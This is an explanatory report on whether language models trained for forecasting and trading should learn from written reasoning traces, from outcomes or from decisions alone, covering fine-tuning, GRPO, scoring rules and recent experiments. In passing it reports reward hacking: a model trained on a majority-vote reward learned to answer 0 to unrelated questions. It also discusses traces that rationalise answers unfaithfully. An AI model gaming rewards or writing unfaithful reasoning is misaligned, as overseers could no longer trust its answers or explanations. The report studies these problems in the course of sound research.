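# Training language models on written reasoning: does it improve decisions under uncertainty?

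## Reasoning traces, noisy outcomes and how models are trained

Large language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the early 2020s, developers found that a model often does better on hard problems if it writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and they began to use these steps as training material. This step-by-step text, which a person or a model can write, is called a reasoning trace, or trace. Traces have worked well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the final answer immediately. Forecasts and trades can't be checked this way. It may take months to learn whether a forecast was right, and the result depends partly on luck. Researchers therefore disagree about whether models in these fields should learn from the reasoning behind good decisions, the results that followed, or the decisions alone.

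### One question, three training examples

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a question from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The question, dated 12 December 2023, was whether SpaceX would successfully launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. It resolved as "yes" on 14 March 2024. The table shows three training examples that a developer could make from this question. The trace and its numbers are illustrative, but the idea of a preliminary test in February comes from the paper.

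| Kind of training | What the model receives | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-only training | The question | The target text "78%" |
| Trace training | The question | The target text "A test in February has an 80% chance of success. After a success, the full flight follows by June with probability 90%; after a failure, 30%. 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Forecast: 78%" |
| Outcome training | The question | A reward for its own trace and forecast, computed once the result is in |

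Decision-only training and trace training both require target text, which the training procedure treats as correct. An expert or a stronger model may write this text. Some developers ask for a structured trace, which follows a fixed template of stages such as context, constraints, comparison of options and action.

The date of writing also matters. Someone who wrote the trace in April 2024 would have known that the flight had succeeded, and could have picked the considerations that pointed that way. Such an after-the-fact trace is one source of leakage, meaning information from after the decision date that reaches the model in training or testing. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two others. Later information can get into the evidence that the forecaster reads, or the outcome can already be in the model's original training text.

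### Supervised fine-tuning

Decision-only training and trace training both use supervised fine-tuning. At each position in the target text the model sees the question and all the target tokens so far, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really does come next. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Training changes the model's weights so as to lower the total

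L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question and yₜ the target token at position t. Each adjustment makes the target token likelier and its competitors less likely.

Training normally applies no loss to the question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to respond to a prompt, and that loss on the prompt would train it to predict what users type. Every token of the response counts equally toward the loss. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) objects to this equal weighting, arguing that only a small fraction of the tokens determines whether an answer is right.

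In trace training, the response is the trace followed by the answer, so the several dozen tokens about the February test together count many times more in the loss than the two or three tokens of "78%". Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, expect that learning to reproduce long reasoning teaches a model how to solve a problem, whereas answers alone might teach it surface correlations. That may be so, but the formula doesn't guarantee it, because the loss measures how closely the model reproduces a text, not whether 78% was a good forecast.

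A middle course is to keep the trace in the context but leave it out of the loss. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a two-stage procedure that applies the loss first to the whole response and then only to the answer tokens. *Why2Speak* (2026) applies the loss only to the model's final decision whether to intervene, and keeps the trace the model wrote before any supervision. It uses only traces that led to the correct decision. The alternative, giving the model the correct answer wherever it had gone wrong and having it explain that answer, would have produced traces written after the fact.

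### Scoring a forecast

Outcome training needs a numerical measure of forecast quality. The usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 78% forecast for the SpaceX flight scores (0.78 − 1)² = 0.048. If the flight had failed, the same forecast would have scored 0.78² = 0.608. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 regardless of the outcome.

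The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is 78%, saying 78% gives an expected score of 0.172, which is better than the 0.22 from saying 100%. Counting correct answers doesn't give forecasters this incentive, because it treats 51% and 99% alike.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 78% chance, about 78 in 100 of them occur. Xu and colleagues point out, using a forecast of 0.7, that calibration is a property of forecasts in aggregate, so no single outcome can confirm or refute it. Researchers usually sort forecasts into bins and average the gap between stated probability and observed frequency, which is called expected calibration error. A well-calibrated forecaster is not necessarily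 useful. If half of all questions resolve as "yes", someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely.

### Reinforcement learning with group-relative rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Much of the work on reasoning uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that computation by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing each answer's reward with their average. Training then makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

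Suppose a model writes four traces about the SpaceX question, ending in forecasts of 90%, 70%, 60% and 40%. The reward is the negative Brier score, as in *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment built on live questions. "Relative" in the table means the reward minus the average reward of the four traces.

| Forecast | Reward if the flight succeeds | Relative | Reward if it fails | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
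| 90% | −0.01 | +0.145 | −0.81 | −0.355 |
| 70% | −0.09 | +0.065 | −0.49 | −0.035 |
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.005 | −0.36 | +0.095 |
| 40% | −0.36 | −0.205 | −0.16 | +0.295 |

The outcome of the launch alone determines which traces the model learns to imitate, regardless of how good their reasoning is. A larger group of answers does not help, because they are all scored against the same launch. Every token in an answer also receives the same credit, as *FIPO* (2026) stresses, so a careless step in the 90% trace is reinforced or discouraged as much as a careful one. If all the answers earn the same reward, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

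Luck averages out over many questions. If flights like this one succeed 78% of the time, the 70% forecast gets an average relative reward of +0.043 and the 90% forecast gets +0.035, so training favours the 70% forecast, which is closer to the true rate.

The original version of GRPO also divides each relative reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes this result. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.13 after a success and 0.24 after a failure, so the division enlarges the relative rewards more after a success. The 90% forecast now scores higher on average than the 70% one, 0.54 to 0.36. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, traced this overconfidence to the division for questions with two outcomes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the analysis to several outcomes, where the distortion can also flatten a forecast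 or move probability between options. Their remedy is to subtract the average and skip the division.

### Why mathematics is the easy case

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained its reasoning model on mathematics with rewards that depended on the final answer and a required format. A rule compares the number in the answer box with the known solution; for programming, test cases check the code. These checks are quick and give the same result every time. A right answer to a hard problem is also good evidence that the reasoning was sound, since few mistaken derivations end at the correct number, though the model may have seen the problem before or found a shortcut.

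A forecast of 78% can be the best anyone could make and still look wrong 22 times in 100. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, object to outcome rewards mainly because they can reinforce a lucky guess and punish a well-supported forecast. The same problem arises in trading, where a position with a 60% chance of gaining a dollar is worth taking despite a 40% chance of losing one.

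Regret is a measure for repeated choices that excludes this kind of luck. It is the reward lost compared with always making the best choice. If one option pays a dollar 60% of the time and another 50%, a player who takes the worse option a hundred times has an expected regret of ten dollars. Bad luck on the better option adds nothing to regret. Researchers use the measure mostly in bandit problems, where a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Computing it requires the true odds, which researchers know in a simulation but not in a real market. Ye and colleagues apply the idea to forecasting, where regret is how far a forecast falls short of the best one that the evidence available on the day could support. Part of the shortfall comes from evidence the forecaster failed to find, and the rest from misjudging the evidence it had.

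Rare events are harder still. If an accident has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, a forecaster who gives the correct 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and one who declares the accident impossible has an expected score of 0.0100. An insurer's business depends on the difference between these two forecasts, but their expected scores differ by only 0.0001.

### Noise, delay and scarcity

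A field is outcome-poor when its results are few, late or so affected by luck that a single result is weak evidence of whether the decision was good. A field can have one of these problems without the others. Luck strongly affects a day trader's results, but they are quick and plentiful. A lopsided national election involves little luck, but happens only every few years.

Noise is the part of the outcome that no forecaster could have foreseen, and it makes forecasters hard to compare. For example, one forecaster says 78% and another says 68% on questions where the true chance is 78%. The first scores better by an average of 0.01 Brier points per question, but luck typically shifts the gap on any one question by 0.08. It takes about 275 independent questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

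For rare events, those 275 questions may not exist. Lee and colleagues give the example of American presidential elections, which are held every four years, so 275 of them would take 1,100 years. Elections in other countries add cases, but their contexts differ, so lessons carry over imperfectly. Lee and colleagues argue that the market price on the day of the question is a better training signal than the outcome unless there are many similar events. But prices have errors too, since a thinly traded market can be far off and traders copy one another.

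Delay is the wait for the answer, which was 93 days in the SpaceX case. Training on questions that have already resolved avoids the wait. But a model that has read about the launch can recall the result without reasoning about it, so the useful questions are mostly those that resolved after the model's original training data ended. Delay therefore makes useful questions scarce even in fields where events are common.

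### Plausible, consistent and faithful traces

A developer who cannot rely on outcomes may want to judge the reasoning directly. To do that, the developer must distinguish between three things that a good-looking trace might be.

The SpaceX trace might simply read well. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. The trace is plausible in this sense because it includes an intermediate step, odds and arithmetic.

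The trace might also support its answer, a property called trace-answer consistency, which a reader can check by reading the trace. The sum comes to 0.78, so the trace would have failed this check if it had ended with "Forecast: 95%". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard called validity, which also requires each step to be correct in itself.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. The model might have settled on 78% because questions about SpaceX tend to resolve as "yes", then chosen odds that produce that number, and the trace would look the same. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing for this by intervening on the trace. If someone changes the February odds from 80% to 40%, the calculation gives 54%, and a model that depends on its steps should lower its forecast accordingly. A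 faithful trace can still lead to a bad forecast, for example if the model wrongly believes the test has already succeeded, writes that down and answers 90% on that basis.

Some papers use "faithfulness" to mean what this report calls trace-answer consistency, and the difference matters for training. A model trained on human explanations learns to write text that resembles them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* notes that when separate explanation generators are trained this way, plausibility is the dominant property of their explanations and nothing guarantees faithfulness. It gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

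### The three positions

Advocates of trace training hold that a model learns more from a worked example of good reasoning than from a bare decision or a single result when there are few results and luck plays a large part in them. Advocates of outcome training answer that only later events can show which reasoning works, so the model should write its own traces and be rewarded according to what happens. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) takes this approach, combining a reward for accuracy with the Brier score. Advocates of decision-only training hold that the choice is what matters and that written reasoning may be only a rationalization of it, so the training signal should apply to the choice itself.

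## The case for training on written reasoning

Advocates of trace training argue from how people learn skilled judgement. An apprentice who sees only a trader's positions and profits has to guess what the trader was looking at. If the trader explains each position, the apprentice can learn the rule behind it, even from a trade that lost money. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, make a similar comparison with mathematics, where a student who sees a master's false starts and abandoned approaches should learn faster than one who sees only finished proofs. The advantage should be greatest in fields where outcomes are scarce, because learning from results is slow there.

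### How much one outcome reveals

Suppose there are 1,024 candidate rules for predicting whether a share will rise or fall over the next month. One of them is right 60% of the time, and the others do no better than chance. To pick out the good rule, a learner needs 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If outcomes always agreed with the good rule, each could supply a whole bit. At 60% agreement, each supplies at most

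1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.029 bits.

The learner therefore needs at least about 345 outcomes (10 / 0.029), or nearly 29 years of monthly results. But a learner who keeps the rule with the best record needs roughly 750 outcomes to choose correctly 95% of the time. If the good rule is right only 55% of the time, the minimum rises from 345 to about 1,400.

A single correct trace can supply all ten bits. If only one of the 1,024 rules uses order growth, the sentence "Orders have grown for two quarters running, so I expect a rise" identifies it, whether the share then rises or falls. But someone must first have discovered that rule from a longer record, economic theory or experience in another market. A model trained on traces picks up the writer's mistakes as quickly as the writer's knowledge. This training is most useful where good judgement already exists and the learner has too few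 outcomes to rediscover it.

People who train models make the same complaint about rewards in general. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a software library for training models, estimates that common reinforcement learning methods yield roughly one bit of information per episode, or attempt at a task. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that long tasks with a pass-or-fail result yield less than one bit per million tokens the model writes. Luck reduces these figures further, and extra attempts at the same question don't make up for it, because they are all scored against the same outcome.

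Counting bits can also overstate the value of a written trace. Much of the information in a text concerns its wording, and *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) suggests that only a fraction of what a model absorbs in supervised fine-tuning is relevant to the task, whereas all the information in a reward concerns success. Reinforcement learning has also worked well in language models, which *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats as a puzzle for anyone who relies on the bit count alone.

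*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by giving both methods the same underlying information as models learn to use chemistry software. Fine-tuning showed the model the correct sequence of software calls token by token, while reinforcement learning gave it one number per attempt for how well its calls matched that sequence. On a 100-point measure of choosing the right tools, fine-tuning alone scored 9.0 points higher for Qwen3-4B, but only 1.4 higher for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.3 higher for Llama-3.1-8B. With an accurate reward, two of the three models lost very little by learning from a single number per attempt. The case for traces therefore depends heavily on rewards being noisy or scarce.

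### CoT information

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, put the argument in general form. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a trace. They treat a rule as a function h that takes an input and produces both a trace and an answer. A learner can easily tell two rules apart if they rarely produce the same trace and answer, so the measure of how well one example separates them is

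I(h₁, h₂) = −log P(h₁ and h₂ give the same trace and the same answer),

where P is the probability over inputs and the logarithm is natural. Let h* be the true rule, and call a rule bad if its answers differ from those of h* on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The CoT information I(ε) is the smallest value of I(h*, h) among the bad rules. It measures how quickly examples expose the bad rule that is hardest to detect.

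Suppose the learner considers |H| rules, discards every rule that fails to reproduce all the traces and answers so far, and picks any survivor. A bad rule survives one example with probability at most e^(−I(ε)), and m examples with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). Adding this up over all the rules, the chance that any bad one survives is at most δ once the number of examples reaches

m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε).

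With answers alone, the same reasoning gives a bound with ε in place of I(ε). Suppose there are again 1,024 rules, but the answers don't depend on luck, and we want an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. The numerator is then 9.93, and the bound for answers alone is 199 examples. If every bad rule matches the true rule's trace and answer on at most one input in ten, I(ε) is at least 2.3, and five examples with traces are enough.

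If the trace states the whole rule, no bad rule ever matches it, so I(ε) is infinite and one example is enough. If the traces are unrelated to the answers, they don't help. Altabaa and colleagues also prove that I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so under their assumptions traces cannot make learning slower. A matching lower bound shows that the number of examples needed does depend on I(ε). With fewer than log(1/δ) / I(ε) examples, there is a chance of at least δ that some rule with an error of ε or more still fits everything the learner has seen.

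They checked the formula on two toy problems. The first used finite automata, simple machines that move from state to state as they read a string of symbols, then accept or reject it. The trace was the list of states. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that one example with a trace would be worth about 600 without, and simulations over 500 trials found a gain of 100 to 1,000 times. In the second problem, each new symbol depended on a weighted sum of the previous eight. The predicted gain was sixfold and the observed gain about fivefold. The formula predicted both gains well, but they differ by two orders of magnitude, and a developer can't compute I(ε) for a market or an election.

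### Long traces, and too few of them

Hanneke and colleagues proved that when a model trains on reasoning traces, the number of examples it needs doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning. Each token in a trace is a separate example of how to choose the next token, so longer traces provide more information as well as more to learn. With only final answers, the number of examples needed can grow at almost any rate, from not at all up to direct proportion to the length of the reasoning. These results favour traces most for forecasts that take many steps.

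*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) is less reassuring. It analyzes a simplified language model that has to estimate D unknown weights from noisy data points. The model's training traces show gradient descent, which improves an estimate through repeated small corrections. Each trace contains K corrections. The model learns to predict the next correction from the current estimate, and then has to make more than K corrections on new problems.

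Whether it can do so depends on the number of training problems multiplied by K − 1. If each problem comes with more than D data points, this product must exceed D for the model to learn the whole procedure from short samples of it. With 100 unknown weights (D = 100) and three corrections per trace (K = 3), the model needs more than 50 problems. If each problem has only 50 data points, it needs more than 100. These results are exact only in the limit of very large problems.

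Below the threshold, more traces can increase the model's errors. When data points are scarce, a model trained on very few traces makes errors that grow with the square of the number of steps. With somewhat more traces, the errors grow exponentially, because the model has learned to build on its current estimate but not to correct it, so each step magnifies earlier mistakes. With more still, the errors stop growing, and finally the model recovers the correct procedure. Takanami and Pehlevan saw the same worsening and recovery in small attention models trained without the simplifications in their analysis. They suggest this may explain why other researchers have seen performance drop and then recover while fine-tuning on long traces. This is a problem for fields with few recorded outcomes, since experts' traces may be almost as scarce. The analysis does show that traces can teach a model a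 sound way to handle noisy evidence, but every trace in it was correct, and it includes no model trained on outcomes alone.

### When traces are wrong or the task is random

The sample-size bounds above assume realizability, meaning that one of the candidate rules reproduces every trace and answer exactly. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), a more recent refinement, still makes this assumption. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), one wrong step also makes the whole trace wrong, but two good forecasters can reach a forecast of 78% through quite different reasoning.

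The assumption fails when outcomes are partly random. In the share example, outcomes contradict the good rule 40% of the time, so a learner that discards every rule that fails once will usually discard the good one within a few months. A developer can restore the assumption by treating the expert's decision as the correct answer and ignoring the outcome. The bound then gives the number of examples the model needs before it agrees with the expert, but it does not guarantee that the expert's decisions are good.

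Wrong traces cause a different problem. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which some rule fits all the answers but no rule fits any of the traces. A learner that tries to match both then gets no guidance, though it would succeed if it ignored the traces. An analyst who makes good calls by intuition and then writes unrelated explanations would produce such data. For imperfect data, the bound depends on how much worse a rule's traces must be when its answers are worse, and the number of examples grows with one over the square of that quantity. If the quantity is 0.05, the relevant factor is 400 rather than 20, and if it is zero, the bound gives no guarantee.

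Theoretical results for perfect data also do not automatically extend to noisy data. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) considers a learner that receives questions one at a time. A guarantee for perfect data implies one for noisy data when the learner sees only final answers, but not when it sees reasoning traces.

Correct traces can also make learning harder if they come from several people. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) consider two sources that always reach the same right answers by different steps, each covering a different part of the subject. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can learn the task from such a mixture in general, even if it knows who wrote each trace. The same task is easy to learn from one source alone. A modest set of traces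 in a single style avoids the problem, as does an algorithm that can choose which source to ask next. This matters for a firm that pools notes from traders with different methods, because a structured trace makes the headings uniform but the reasoning under them can still differ.

### Distillation and graded steps

Researchers were already training models on written reasoning before this theory was developed. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) trained small models on written rationales and reported that these models outperformed larger ones with less training data. Training a small model on a larger model's output is called distillation, and developers now commonly use reasoning traces as that output.

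A second line of work kept the model's own traces and graded their steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared this "process supervision" with grading only the final result. They trained models to score solutions to competition mathematics problems, using between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and process supervision did better at every amount of data. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports the main result as 78% of test problems solved. Unlike trace training, process supervision gives the model grades for its steps rather than text to copy, but both are based on the belief that a final result is too coarse a signal.

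In mathematics, outcome rewards have since weakened that belief. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason with rewards for the final answer and format. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from graded steps, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps, provided that the training data cover the relevant situations well enough. Both conditions matter in fields with few outcomes. The polynomial factor could be the square of the number of steps, in which case a ten-step problem could need a hundred times as many outcomes. A handful of elections or market crashes also cannot provide good coverage.

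*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how a model rewarded only for predicting whether a solution succeeded can learn to check the solution's steps. If a solution succeeds only when every step is valid, the model has to track the steps to predict well. The effect weakens when the steps only loosely determine the result. This is the case in forecasting, so the reason that outcome rewards replaced graded steps in mathematics applies poorly there.

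### Reinforcement learning with weak rewards

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experimental test of the case for traces in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They first trained several small models on only eight mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward after 55 updates and gained 10.8 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model with far more mathematics in its original training, took 302 updates to come close to its maximum and gained 29.7 points. Llama's correct answers often did not follow from its traces, which suggested that it was memorising the eight answers. Rahman and colleagues use "faithfulness" to describe whether answers follow from traces, but they measured trace-answer consistency, with another model as the judge.

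They then used a 2×2 design to test whether training before the reinforcement learning stage could help Llama. The researchers took the base version of Llama3.2-3B, with and without further pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They fine-tuned each version with supervised learning on the same 43,500 mathematics prompts, using target texts that either kept the long exploratory reasoning or left it out. They used only prompts whose traces ended in the correct answer. The ordinary Instruct version of the model served as a reference.

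Every version then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO under three kinds of weak reward. In the first, the model had eight problems with correct answers. In the second, 70% of the problems were labeled with a wrong answer, which was the model's most common mistake across 96 sampled responses. In the third, the model had no labels and was rewarded for giving the most common answer among 16 of its own attempts. This majority-vote reward is easy to exploit. In an earlier run with it, a Qwen model ended up answering 0 to unrelated science questions, including one where its trace had correctly calculated 68.4 grams.

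| Preparation | Eight problems | 70% wrong labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, reasoning kept | Modest gain | No meaningful gain | Modest gain |
| Base, reasoning removed | Flat or worse | Flat or worse | Flat or worse |
| Further pretraining, reasoning kept | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |
| Further pretraining, reasoning removed | No substantial gain | Modest gain | No substantial gain |
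| Instruct version | Flat or worse | Flat or worse | Flat or worse |

The gains were measured on MATH-500, a second mathematics test and a set of hard science problems. Rahman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on traces is necessary for learning from weak rewards. The table supports this for the eight-problem and majority-vote settings. With wrong labels, the setting closest to unreliable outcomes, traces helped only when the model already had substantial knowledge of the subject from the 52 billion tokens of extra mathematics. With that pretraining, even the model that had not seen the reasoning improved a little, but the model fine-tuned on traces improved clearly more.

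Fine-tuning on traces also raised trace-answer consistency, and the best-performing version had the highest consistency. This fits the researchers' explanation that learning to derive answers reduces the need to memorise them. The measurements used eight prompts at a time, so they are better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it is.

Even the version trained without reasoning had worked solutions in its target text. For a calculus problem, for example, the text rationalised the denominator, split the limit in two and evaluated each part. The researchers removed only the longer exploration before the solution, so the study provides little evidence about decision-only training, where the target is just "78%". The text with reasoning was also longer, at about 1 billion tokens in total against 0.27 billion. Rahman and colleagues regard this difference as negligible beside the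 52 billion tokens of pretraining, which is reasonable for the versions that had that pretraining. Of the two that did not, the one trained with reasoning received almost four times as much fine-tuning text, which could account for some of its advantage.

In all of these runs, training on traces prepared the model for reinforcement learning but did not replace it. Someone who favors outcome training could accept every result in the table and still argue that the final stage should reward outcomes.

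### Fixed answers and uncertain ones

The most serious objection is that these are mathematics problems with fixed answers. The researchers could discard any trace that ended in the wrong answer, and in mathematics the remaining traces are mostly sound. STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own successful traces, relies on the same filter. Forecasting has no such filter, because a careless trace may lead to a forecast that turns out to be right by luck.

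The noise in forecasting outcomes also differs from the noise in mathematics labels. A wrong label on a mathematics problem is an error, so a model that does well despite 70% wrong labels has presumably learned to rely on its own derivations over the reward. A forecaster should not learn to do this, because if events it calls 90% likely keep failing to happen, those failures are the evidence that its forecasts need correcting.

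The best reply is that models mainly learn a procedure from traces, and people can check a procedure without waiting for the outcome. In the SpaceX example, a reader can confirm before the launch that the trace allows for both a successful and a failed February test and that the arithmetic is right. Luck in the launch greatly reduces what a model can learn from the result, but not what it can learn from the procedure. In one respect, the wrong labels were also a harder test than luck, because they always rewarded the model's most common mistake, whereas good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many questions.

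This reply is convincing about the structure of a forecast, and it gives a good reason to expect traces to help when outcomes are scarce. Finding out whether they do help requires direct tests, such as those with four-stage traces in simulated trading, and experiments that corrupt the steps to see whether their content matters. The reply is much weaker about the numbers used in the forecast. A reader can check the multiplication, but not whether the February test had an 80% chance of success. The trace's author could only have learned that from the results of earlier tests, and if there were few of them, writing the 80% down doesn't make it any more certain.

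## The case for training on outcomes alone

Good written reasoning from experts is scarce, so advocates of outcome training do without it. They let the model write its own reasoning and reward it for accurate forecasts, because only outcomes can show whether an estimate such as 80% is about right.

### Few good traces, many outcomes

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* makes the practical argument that detailed, correct reasoning traces are difficult to obtain because people find forecasting hard, whereas new outcomes arrive every day. Developers can score a forecast immediately if the event has already happened but is too recent to appear in the model's original training data.

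Reasoning traces are easy to get. The same researchers paid $15 for 10,000 forecasting traces from the model Grok-3-Mini, but they had no assurance that the reasoning was good. Imitation also limits how well a model can perform. Lee and colleagues point out that it will be difficult for a model that learns only to match market prices to beat the market.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) prefer outcomes to a second model's opinion of the reasoning because the second model sees the same evidence as the forecaster and may share its biases. The outcome adds information that neither of them had.

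Some fields, such as elections, produce few outcomes to train on, so advocates propose pooling questions from many fields. A model that has forecast thousands of court rulings, appointments and sports results may learn to look up how often such things happen, to check deadlines and to lower its confidence when the evidence is old. If these habits carry over to elections, the model doesn't need hundreds of elections to learn them. The case for outcome training in such fields depends on whether the habits carry over.

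### Why honest probabilities earn the best score

The reward must also give the model a reason to state the probability that its evidence supports. Suppose the evidence gives an event a probability p and the forecaster states q. The Brier score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster's choice of q doesn't affect the last term. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so only the honest forecast has the best expected score, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

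The last term depends on the evidence. In the SpaceX example, where p is 78%, it is 0.172. A forecaster who waits for the February test will say 90% after a success and 30% after a failure, and the average of p(1 − p) over the two cases is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.114. The score therefore rewards both honesty and the search for better evidence. Xu and colleagues describe the goal as forecasts that are as sharp as possible, meaning close to 0% or 100%, while remaining calibrated.

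Some researchers instead use the logarithmic score, which is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Higher scores are better. The expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, so this rule is proper too. It is much more sensitive than the Brier score to errors in forecasting rare events. If an accident has a 1% chance, forecasting 0.1% instead of 1% worsens the expected Brier score by less than 1% and the expected logarithmic score by about 25%.

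### Questions from the news

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used this approach to train a model called OpenForecaster. The researchers collected about 248,000 articles that five news outlets had published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model drafted three questions from each article, and another discarded those that were unclear or that the article did not answer, leaving 52,183 of roughly 745,000. A typical question asks who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The answers are mostly names of people and places, and none are numbers.

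The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) that already wrote reasoning before its answers. For each question, the model wrote eight traces, each ending in one answer and a stated confidence. GRPO then compared the traces' rewards without dividing by the standard deviation. The prompt included up to five short news extracts, all published at least a month before the question resolved. The researchers also added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

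For the final test, the researchers wrote 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, using five news outlets that had not supplied any training questions. They did not look at the results until they had settled the design. OpenForecaster answered 33% of the questions correctly. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, a model from the same family with about 29 times as many parameters, but less accurate than some other large models. On the Brier score, which also takes confidence into account, it beat GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

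With 302 questions, the margin of error on the 33% is about five percentage points either way, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The test set contains only questions that another model could answer with a web search after the event. This removes faulty questions but may favour events that the press covered clearly.

### Rewards for answers and for confidence

The researchers adapted the reward because a question about the next prime minister has no fixed list of options. If the model states confidence q in its answer, they score it 1 − (1 − q)² when the answer is right and −q² when it is wrong. They call this a Brier score, but unlike with the usual Brier score, higher is better. An answer given with zero confidence always scores zero.

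The formula gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the ordinary Brier score of the stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward to train models on short-answer questions outside forecasting. The paper showed that this reward encourages a model to choose the answer to which it assigns the highest probability and to state that probability as its confidence.

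The OpenForecaster researchers compared this reward with two others. One gave one point for a right answer, regardless of confidence. The other added that point to the Brier score, so a right answer received two points before the deduction for confidence. The last column of the table shows the average reward when an answer has a 5% chance of being right and the model states 5% as its confidence.

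| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Average at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Brier only | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 0.0025 |
| Accuracy + Brier | 2 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 0.0525 |

On 207 validation questions from the *Guardian*, the accuracy-only reward led to very poor calibration. The average Brier score fell below zero, so the model would have done better by always stating zero confidence. If a model states the same confidence for every answer, a score below zero means its confidence is more than twice its accuracy. This is unsurprising, since the accuracy-only reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

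With the Brier-only reward, the model instead failed by answering "Unknown", with almost no confidence, in about 40% of cases. Under this reward, as the table shows, a guess with an accurately stated 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 more on average than a useless answer. Under the combined reward it earns 0.0525 more, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The combined reward also gave higher accuracy and an equally good Brier score.

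The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly. If one of eight traces names the right person with 5% confidence and the others say "Unknown", the extra point raises that trace's reward from 0.0975 to 1.0975, which gives training a much stronger signal that the guess was worth making.

### What the model learned to write

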